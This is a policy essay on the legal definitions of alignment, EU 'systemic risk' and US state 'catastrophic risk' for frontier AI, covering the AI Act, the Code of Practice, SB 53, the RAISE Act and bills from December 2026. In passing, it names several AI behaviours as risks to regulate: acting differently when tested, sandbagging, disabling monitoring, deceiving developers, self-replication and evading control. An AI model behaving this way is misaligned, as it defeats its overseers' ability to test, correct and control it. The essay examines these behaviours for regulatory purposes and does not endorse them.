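There is a good case for leaving "alignment" undefined in law until researchers can measure it. If a statute required models to be aligned, companies couldn't prove that they had complied and regulators would struggle to prove that they hadn't, so officials might enforce the duty only against companies they disliked. The definition would also have to say whose intentions or values count. Governments disagree about that, as the American dispute over "woke AI" shows, and whoever defined sound values in law would gain considerable power over what models say.

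A bad definition is also hard to remove. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this danger "governance misspecification", which occurs when a law regulates a proxy for its real target and the proxy stops matching that target. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a high-performance computer by a fixed speed, and the government had to update the figure six times within a decade. A legal test for alignment could go wrong faster, because developers would train models to pass it. Christiano calls his own definition of alignment "extremely imprecise" and thinks a better one may have to wait for significant progress on the problem.

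Law can demand evidence about behaviour without defining the property behind it. Regulators approve medicines that work in trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. The state laws' deception clause already takes this approach, since it concerns what a model did to its developer's controls. The Code partly addresses whose intentions count. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a specification of how they intend each model to behave, including its principles and how it should rank conflicting instructions. A regulator can then compare the model's behaviour with the developer's stated intentions, although a developer could still write a bad specification and meet it fully.

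This reply is convincing as advice to legislators, but the comparison with medicine is imperfect because a model, unlike a drug, might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Evidence about a model's behaviour is therefore worth much less if it comes only from tests the model might recognise. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor models after release and, in most cases, to give independent evaluators access to a version with the fewest safeguards and to any available record of the model's reasoning. It also calls for developers to disclose the limits of their safety measures, such as the risk that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

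The larger weakness in the current texts is in what happens after a developer finds evidence of misalignment. California, for example, requires developers to report some kinds of deception, but that duty doesn't itself require them to stop using the model. Legislators could address this without defining alignment. They could require developers to state in advance which observed behaviours, such as disabling monitoring or sandbagging, would make them restrict a model, and to restrict it if those behaviours appear.

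## Systemic risk in research and in European law

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that failure will spread through connected institutions. The EU AI Act uses the same term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, even if no failure spreads between institutions. As a result, the Act covers some dangers that researchers don't usually call systemic, such as help with biological weapons, and doesn't easily cover others that they do.

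### Failure that spreads

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, an American money market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of its debt, a little over 1% of the fund's assets. This small loss pushed the fund's share price below one dollar, which investors had assumed could not happen. They then withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds, including funds that held no Lehman debt, and ordinary companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans struggled to borrow.

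*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes a widely used definition of financial systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". Institutions can fail together because they owe each other money, because they hold the same bad assets, or because frightened customers treat them alike.

In 2003 the OECD extended the idea to other systems that society depends on, such as health, transport and telecommunications. Carey gives the example of air travel, which lets aid reach a disaster quickly but also helped COVID-19 spread. In the OECD's version, a small local problem still becomes a large one by spreading through connections.

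### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk in point 65, and the July 2026 amendments to the Act left it unchanged. The definition has four main parts.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Point 64 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2024 might fall below the standard by 2026 even though it is still just as dangerous.

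"Specific" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, disinformation is not specific to advanced models, because a small model can write a false news story. On a looser reading it could be, if advanced models make disinformation much more persuasive. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter favour a strict reading. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, they call this part of the definition its "core component" and say they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

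The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". This phrase reflects the Act's main legal basis, which is the EU's authority to regulate its internal market. A major attack or epidemic in Europe would easily qualify, but a disaster confined to another continent might not, unless it also disrupted European trade.

The impact must come either from the models' "reach" or from actual or foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act does not define reach, but its other provisions link it to the number of users. Reach alone can't be enough, because Article 3 defines risk in terms of harm, and a popular model that harms nobody poses no risk. The phrase "society as a whole" is so broad that the list of harms excludes very little.

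Finally, the impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on the model, and then to their customers. If a model has a flaw, thousands of products can inherit it. This part of the definition is closest to the financial meaning, although the harm passes down from a supplier instead of between institutions that depend on one another. It fits weapons less well, because a terrorist can get help from a chatbot without any value chain, although every product built on the model might offer the same help.

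### How a model is classified

The Act classifies models before anyone identifies a particular risk. Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above its compute threshold, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII in making that decision, including the model's size, training data, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

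The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer can argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but must prove this. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

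A developer can therefore face the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models before anyone has shown that its model could cause any harm listed in Article 3(65). The definition matters mainly later, when the developer contests the classification or decides which risks to assess.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that a model's full capabilities may become clear only after release. Training computation is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the number of models above the compute threshold keeps growing. Carey estimated that there were about 25 in 2025, and the Code's chairs cited estimates that there would be hundreds within a few years. Many of those models will be far from the most advanced, so unless the Commission raises the threshold, "systemic risk" will cover many ordinary models.

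### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Developers who sign the Code of Practice commit to assessing four "specified" systemic risks for every model that the Act classifies as having systemic risk:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes an attack or accident possible, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain a weapon, or by making the weapon more destructive.
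- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations and where people can't tell that it is happening.

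Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They start with a list of possible risks to the interests that Article 3(65) protects. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, threats to economic security, concentration of power and harm to animals. For each risk, developers examine what could cause it and whether it has three "essential characteristics": it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread through the value chain. They also consider whether the harm would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to set off other harms, but under the Code these are only contributing characteristics.

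If a chatbot with millions of users reinforces racial stereotypes, the impact could easily be large, and discrimination is among the Code's examples. But much weaker models also produce stereotypes, so the developer can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. The developer cannot drop any of the four specified risks this way.

Recital 110 of the Act is much broader than the Code's list of four risks. It mentions bias, loss of privacy and disinformation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It also mentions an event that leads to a "chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, which is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk. Under the Code, a chain reaction makes a risk more likely to count as systemic, but it is not required.

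The Code also sets looser requirements for judging whether these other risks are acceptable. For the four specified risks, a developer must define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, the developer can use different criteria if such levels would be unsuitable. In both cases, it commits to proceeding with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

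### The same term in the Digital Services Act

The EU had already used "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. That law doesn't define the term. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from their services every year, take measures to reduce them and undergo an outside audit. The risks it lists include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

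Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that "systemic risk" means much the same thing in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Both laws protect a broad and largely overlapping set of interests. The Digital Services Act refers to risks "in the Union" and the AI Act to an impact "on the Union market", but Palumbo doubts that the difference matters much, because both laws are based on the EU's power over the internal market. Both can also apply to the same product, such as the image generator that Meta built into Instagram. If a large platform handles the risks of a built-in model properly under the Digital Services Act, it is presumed to have met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant risks of a different kind appear.

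Palumbo notes that a platform's risks are systemic because of its huge audience, while a model with few customers can pose a systemic risk because of what it can do. This difference probably matters more than the similarities. If a video platform's recommendations push thousands of teenagers towards eating disorders, the Digital Services Act applies however simple the algorithm is. If a chatbot does the same to as many teenagers, its developer can question whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, as the AI Act requires. The Digital Services Act is therefore better suited to harms from wide use, and the AI Act to harms from new abilities.

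### What researchers call systemic

The *International AI Safety Report* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the 2025 edition, the systemic risks included disruption of labour markets, dependence on a few dominant suppliers, environmental damage and loss of privacy. The 2026 edition focuses on labour markets and human autonomy, including the possibility that people who rely on AI will lose skills or stop thinking critically. It treats loss of control as a malfunction, and weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use, so none of the Code's four specified risks is in the report's systemic category.

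The difference in how the two documents use "systemic risk" is not a simple misunderstanding, because some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code had to follow the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, while the report could use its own categories.

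| Source | What makes a risk systemic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Failure spreads between connected institutions | One fund's loss starts withdrawals from similar funds |
| OECD, 2003 | It threatens a system that society depends on | A disease spreads through air travel |
| Digital Services Act | It comes from a very large platform or search engine | Recommendations distort an election debate |
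| AI Act | It is specific to the most capable models and has a large impact | A model gives expert help with a biological weapon |
| *International AI Safety Report* | It comes from the wide use of AI across society | Automation reduces employment in many occupations |

Other researchers use "systemic risk" as broadly as Recital 110 does. Risto Uuk and colleagues published a taxonomy in 2024 with thirteen categories of systemic risk, ranging from environmental harm to loss of control. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked 76 experts, in fields from weapons to discrimination, about 27 ways to reduce systemic risks. The three measures that stood out were incident reports and the sharing of security information, outside audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release. The audits and assessments cover one model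 at a time, which fits the AI Act's meaning of systemic risk better than the financial one.

Some researchers are most concerned about slow, cumulative harm. Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe need not come from one decisive event, because smaller disruptions could weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI steadily replaces both, people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. These arguments are speculative, but they describe a possible catastrophe with no single dangerous model and no single moment when someone could report an incident.

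### Four test cases

A model helping someone make a weapon is the case the AI Act covers best, and the Code singles it out. It is not a systemic risk in the financial sense, because one person with one tool causes the harm directly. An engineered epidemic might later overwhelm hospitals and supply chains, but the Code would cover the risk even without those effects.

*Many firms fail together because they rely on one model.* Suppose a hundred banks use the same model to assess loans, and an update makes it reject almost every small business. Credit becomes scarce across the economy, although no bank has done anything unusual. This is a clear systemic risk in the financial sense. Ordinary software has already caused similar failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

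The case also fits most of Article 3(65), because the model has wide reach and the fault spreads down the value chain. The link to high-impact capabilities is again hard to establish, since a mediocre model could fail in the same way. A regulator could reply that banks depend on the model because it is so capable. Signatories to the Code must consider risks to critical sectors and economic security, but they might not know how many banks rely on their model for the same decision. EU financial law partly addresses this by letting supervisors oversee technology suppliers that are critical to banks.

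*Agents from several developers interact badly.* An AI agent carries out tasks, such as buying goods or trading shares, with little supervision. If one company's agents sell when prices fall and another's sell when they see heavy selling, each may work well alone, but together they can cause a crash. Something similar happened in May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes before they mostly recovered.

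The Code covers some of this. Besides collusion, it lists "mis-coordination" and conflict with other AI systems as sources of systemic risk, and it suggests safety measures such as special communication protocols for agents. But each developer assesses its own model, and each could reasonably find the risk acceptable. The Code encourages developers to cooperate but makes nobody responsible for testing their agents together. Financial supervisors can come closer to such joint testing by running stress tests across many banks at once.

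*People gradually come to depend on AI decisions.* A tax authority might let a model recommend which returns to investigate, then stop training its own investigators. After ten years, it could not switch the model off without giving up most investigations. There is already some evidence that skills can fade. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using an AI assistant and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

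The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* would treat this dependence as a systemic risk to human autonomy, but the AI Act covers it weakly, because dependence can arise without a frontier model and without any single decision causing serious harm. The best argument for including it relies on the Code's definition of loss of control, since an authority that depends too heavily on a model to switch it off has arguably lost the ability to shut it down. However, the Code's examples of how control might be lost, such as deception and self-replication, mostly concern the model's own behaviour.

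### The proposal to measure reach

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), on how regulators might take wide use into account. The study focuses on biases that seem trivial in one conversation but matter across millions. For example, a chatbot that changes the mind of one user in 200 about a policy changes 50 minds if it has 10,000 users and 250,000 if it has 50 million.

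The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because otherwise almost every internet user would count for every major model. Each month, larger providers would report how many people in the EU had sent a model more than a set number of requests. Companies that offer a model through their own apps would report too, since the model's developer may see one business customer where there are a million users. Regulators would then add up the figures for each model. The study suggests that reach should become relevant only at millions of users, but it sets no exact threshold because nobody has reliable data yet.

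Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They argue that it still matters because its harms are probably happening already, while the probability of catastrophic harms is disputed. They also acknowledge that a test based on reach could burden more companies and divert attention from the most dangerous capabilities.

The proposal is practical, and both Recital 111 and Annex XIII support considering reach, but it might achieve little under the current Code. Röttger and colleagues, working from the Code's third draft, thought most of its duties were general enough to apply to bias. Under the final Code, a developer could still decide that bias was not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it out of the assessment, even if the Commission had classified its model because of the model's reach. A count of users also doesn't show how people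 use a model. A model that runs 30 power stations may have few users and still be critical. Such uses are outside the study's scope, as are the effects of AI on labour markets.

### Is the term too vague?

Carey mainly criticizes the Act for making uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the models that exist at the time, and its compute threshold does not specify which harms to prevent. Carey compares this with EU rules on fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the rules because catching only the large fish left a weaker breeding stock. A law based on unsettled science can become outdated in the same way.

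Carey also objects that developers help decide what counts as a systemic risk, and expects them to favour risks they can measure. The third draft of the Code, which Carey discusses, had already moved threats to fundamental rights to a secondary list. Another complaint is that the Act attaches most of its duties to models, although people encounter harm through systems. It attaches few separate duties to a general-purpose system built on a model with systemic risk, unless the system also counts as high-risk.

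Some of this criticism is too strong. The final Code describes four risks in reasonable detail, so "systemic risk" is no longer an empty term for developers who sign it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which weakens Carey's objection that the compute threshold wrongly assumes smaller models are safe. The concern about measurable risks is better supported, since the final Code requires capability levels only for the four specified risks and gives developers more freedom over the rest.

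Theodoros Karathanasis, a researcher in Grenoble, makes a narrower criticism of the Act's wording. According to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary by his research group, the Act's use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact" leaves it unclear what the source of the risk is and how large its effects must be. A developer could then admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic. The Code prevents this for the four risks it specifies, but a developer could still do it for others, as in the example of the chatbot that reinforces stereotypes.

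The main defence of a vague term is that regulators can adapt it without waiting for a new law. The European Commission says it may change the current compute threshold and add others so that the rules keep singling out the most advanced models. It can also update the Annex XIII criteria. This is a real advantage because a fixed list of dangers or abilities could be out of date within a year. The AI Office has also begun to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

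The Commission can update the thresholds and criteria that determine which models the rules cover, but only the EU's legislature can change Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could still interpret "specific" loosely, which would bring in more of the harms from shared dependence and wide use. The Code's chairs instead want it to limit the duties to risks at the frontier. That would focus a small regulator on the most severe dangers, but it would leave most of what researchers call systemic risk to other laws.

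## Catastrophic risk in US state laws

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois center on "catastrophic risk" rather than the EU's "systemic risk". California's definition, which New York has since adopted, is much more exact than the EU's. It sets thresholds for casualties and dollar losses, and it lists what a model must be doing when it causes the harm. This makes it fairly easy to apply, but it covers harms far smaller than researchers usually mean by "catastrophe" and leaves out some very large ones.

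### California's definition, part by part

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

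- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Act defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". Courts usually call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated it. A developer could hardly argue that biological attacks or loss of control are unforeseeable, because the Act's findings name both as concerns. "Material" is harder to interpret. Suppose again that an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. If "material" refers only to probability, this risk may be too unlikely to count. If it refers to how much a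 risk should matter to a careful company, this risk surely counts, because it amounts to an expected ten deaths a year. The casualty and damage figures already deal with severity, which supports the first reading, but that reading would oddly exclude some of the worst disasters.

The developer's work includes "development, storage, use, or deployment". Storage matters because someone might steal the weights of a model that the company never released. The model must contribute materially to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the main cause. A chatbot contributes materially if it solves a step that a terrorist group's chemist couldn't, but not if it only corrects the spelling in the chemist's order for equipment.

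Evading control is the broadest item on the list because the Act doesn't require the model to commit a crime or use a weapon afterwards. A model that escapes its developer's control and then causes a fatal accident could qualify. The item on crimes is narrower, and questions of intent make it difficult to apply. Murder in California requires malice, which can include a conscious disregard for human life, so a court would have to imagine a human doing what the model did and decide what that human would have known.

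SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). This would cover an answer that also appears in a textbook, but not one available only from a rival company's chatbot. The exclusion is less clear when a model combines details from forty scientific papers into one working procedure, but it probably doesn't apply, because only the separate details were public. The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

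### Five cases with numbers

These cases assume that the model made a material contribution and that the developer could have foreseen the harm.

Suppose a nerve agent attack kills 45 people, and a model gave the attackers expert-level help. The deaths alone fall short of the Act's threshold of more than 50 people, but the Act counts serious injuries together with deaths, so six serious injuries would bring the total to 51. Summaries often omit this. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, at one point describes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths". The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured about 50. An attack like that would probably meet the threshold, though only just.

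The threshold is also less clear-cut before an event than after it, because the definition concerns a risk. Suppose a developer estimates that an attack would kill 45 people, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 15. The chance of more than 50 deaths is then more than one in three. A developer therefore can't dismiss the risk just because its central estimate is below the threshold.

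If three linked attacks killed 20 people each, the total of 60 would meet the Act's threshold only if they counted as one incident, and the Act does not define "incident". The Tokyo attackers released sarin on five trains, and most people would call that one attack. But if three unrelated groups got the same recipe from the same model and used it months apart, a court would probably find three incidents, each too small to meet the threshold. This second case is quite plausible with AI, because all users of a popular model can exploit the same flaw.

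In insurance law, billions of dollars can depend on such a word. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether the two plane crashes were one "occurrence" or two. The cover was worth about $3.5 billion per occurrence, and the answer differed between insurers, depending on the wording that bound them.

*An AI agent steals $900 million in cryptocurrency.* The agent acts without supervision, so the conduct is on the list, and "property" includes intangible property. But the loss is below the $1 billion threshold. The incident still wouldn't qualify if it also killed 45 people and seriously injured nobody else, because the casualty and property tests are alternatives and the Act doesn't combine them. The threshold isn't adjusted for inflation either, so it will fall in real terms as prices rise. If they rise by 3% a year,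 $1 billion in 2036 will be worth about $740 million in 2026 money.

*A cyberattack causes share prices to fall.* Suppose an unsupervised agent does $100 million of damage to a bank's computers and the bank's shares lose $5 billion in value. The Assembly committee's analysis lists a rule that lost equity value is not property damage, so only the $100 million counts. This rule makes sense because share prices are a poor measure of physical or financial destruction. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot made a factual mistake in an advertisement, though that mistake would not have met other parts of the definition.

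A model could contribute to sixty deaths through conduct that the Act does not list, and this would not count as a catastrophic risk. For example, it might give expert help with a truck bomb made from ordinary explosives, or recommend wrong drug doses to nurses who check its work too quickly. Neither case involves a listed weapon, unsupervised conduct or a loss of control.

A more important case is a hacker who uses a model to shut down a power grid during a heatwave. The item on cyberattacks applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the hacker is overseeing it. The state could argue that choosing a target and letting the agent do the rest isn't meaningful oversight. That argument gets stronger as agents need less guidance, but even if many people die, the attack seems to fall outside the definition when a skilled hacker directs every step.

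### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

California's first attempt at a definition was broader. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, used the term "critical harm". It set the casualty threshold at "mass casualties", without a number, and the damage threshold at $500 million, adjusted for inflation.

| Text | Status | Casualties | Damage | How the harm must arise |
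|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Bill, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million or more | Listed weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes with limited oversight; comparable grave harms |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Repealed before taking effect | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion or more | Listed weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention |
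| SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Listed weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and four crimes; evading control |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | Enacted, in effect January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

SB 1047 would have covered most of the cases that SB 53 misses. It included a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so it would have applied to the case of the hacker and the power grid. Its phrase "series of cyberattacks" would have made it easier to count linked events together. Its rule on crimes covered any offence in the state's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which includes some forms of manslaughter. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which might have included the truck bomb.

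SB 53 is broader in other respects. It lists evading control, which SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not mention. Its exclusion for public information is also stricter in one way. SB 1047 would have let a developer point to the same information from a smaller AI model outside that bill's scope, but SB 53 does not. However, SB 1047's exclusion covered only information an ordinary person could reasonably get, so an obscure source might not have counted as public.

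In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the definition of critical harm.

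The first objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In SB 53's findings, the legislature conceded that smaller models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this may require new legislation.

The bigger change was in how the bills used the definition. SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down fully. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk, describe how they manage it and follow their own framework, but it sets no maximum acceptable level of that risk. It also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from such a risk.

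An open-ended definition is hardest to justify in a law that bans products, because companies need to know in advance what is forbidden. SB 1047 combined an open-ended definition with a ban. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so a broader definition would have been easier to justify, but its drafters narrowed the definition too.

Much of the narrowing happened late. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) gives the July 2025 threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text halved the number of people, but the Assembly committee's September analysis lists many changes that narrowed the bill to answer opponents. The legislature dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed models below the compute threshold. It also added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share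 values.

The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and set its threshold at 100 casualties. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) preferred that text to California's law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it required reasonable safeguards and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. This would have given the state some recourse if a company failed to protect the public. The amendment of March 2026 adopted California's definition, which halved the casualty threshold, and dropped the ban on releasing such models, which had been the strongest consequence of reaching that threshold.

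Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added the yearly outside audits that California had dropped. Audits make it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and then ignore it. But an auditor checking compliance must use the law's terms, so a company that never considered ordinary explosives could still pass.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports their emphasis on disclosure. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing specific safeguards into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty not to release a model with unreasonable risks, because such a duty doesn't go out of date in the same way.

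### How low the threshold is

Developers' frameworks mostly describe much larger harms than the state laws do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar figures when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, these thresholds are 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for damage. The thresholds in xAI's August 2025 framework were much closer to those in the state laws, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

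SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address whether a model could contribute to 51 serious injuries, even if the company reserves the word "catastrophic" for something far worse. The practical difference may be smaller than the gap between the two thresholds, because developers usually test what a model can do rather than estimate how many people it could harm. A model that gives expert help with a nerve agent would concern a company under either the law's threshold or its own. The difference matters more for theft and cyberattacks, where a $2 billion loss is quite possible but a $200 billion loss is hard to imagine.

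Researchers often use an even higher threshold. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggest that a disaster with 10,000 deaths would not be a global catastrophe, but one with 10 million would be. A 2022 federal law on preparing for global catastrophes uses a similar scale, referring to events that could set back or destroy human civilisation. The Future of Life Institute's definition of an existential catastrophe is stricter because it requires the damage to be permanent.

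California's legislators knew about these larger concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the earlier bill, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of risks up to human extinction. But the definition that became law puts a risk of 51 serious injuries and a risk of extinction in the same category, "catastrophic", with the same duties. SB 53 does allow developers to set several tiers of capability in their frameworks, so a company can choose to treat the worst risks more strictly.

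The low threshold is mostly a strength in a disclosure law. A model that could help kill 60 people may be an early version of one that could help kill far more, and regulators would learn little if they heard only about the second. The drawback is that readers of a company's transparency report can't tell from the term "catastrophic risk" alone whether the company is worried about a robbery or a pandemic.

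### How narrow the definition is

The definition is narrower than the research sense because a catastrophe must come from a single incident involving conduct on the list. If a government used AI to fake evidence, identify opponents and take permanent control of a country, many researchers would call that a catastrophe. Under SB 53 it would count only if it also involved listed conduct, such as help with a listed weapon or unsupervised killing by the model. Mass manipulation is not on the list, although the EU's Code of Practice treats it as one of four specified systemic risks. The definition also does not cover a chatbot that encourages 60 users to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations. States address that danger mainly through separate chatbot laws.

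Discrimination is also outside California's definition. A hiring tool could unfairly reject 100,000 women without creating a catastrophic risk, since nobody would die and no property would be lost. Colorado's 2024 AI law, by contrast, treated discrimination as the main harm. It required companies that developed or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, race or sex. The hiring tool could fall under that law even if it unfairly rejected only one woman.

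Colorado's legislature postponed its law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. The new law mostly requires companies to tell people when automated tools help make important decisions about them, and to let them correct errors and ask for human review. It leaves discrimination largely to existing civil rights law. Of the two American approaches to defining AI harm, the one based on catastrophe has lasted better so far, perhaps because it affects only a few very large companies.

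### The California bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced several bills that would change the state's approach. None is law, and the legislature will start serious work on them in January 2027.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the act would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that makes AI more capable, and the improved AI then does the next round. The act would also lower the compute threshold for frontier models from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The earlier example model, with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data, would then be a frontier model in California as well.

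Adding self-improvement would extend the definition beyond incidents of harm. Many researchers worry about a model designing its successor, even if this doesn't directly hurt anyone or destroy property, because capabilities might then grow faster than people can test or control them. Under SB 53, a developer must connect that worry to a specific incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Treating self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right would bring the law closer to the research meaning, in which the most important dangers may be visible only as a trend.

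Self-improvement is difficult to define. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments, so a very broad definition would cover ordinary work at every large AI company. A very narrow one would apply only once people were no longer involved at all. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems.

AB 1 would also give the term more legal consequences. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess catastrophic risk both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers, and its emergency services office could issue orders to contain an incident. The bill would extend incident reporting too.

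A large developer would be defined by its spending instead of its revenue, with a threshold of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A well-funded laboratory with no products has no revenue, so it is currently exempt from SB 53's heavier duties even if it trains one of the world's most capable models. The new test would cover such a laboratory if its spending exceeded the threshold.

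SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go much further. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and advancing AI. Independent evaluators would check these reports, and the emergency services office could limit the deployment of frontier models. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would cap the share of computing power companies spend on AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using new models for AI research. It could also lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance.

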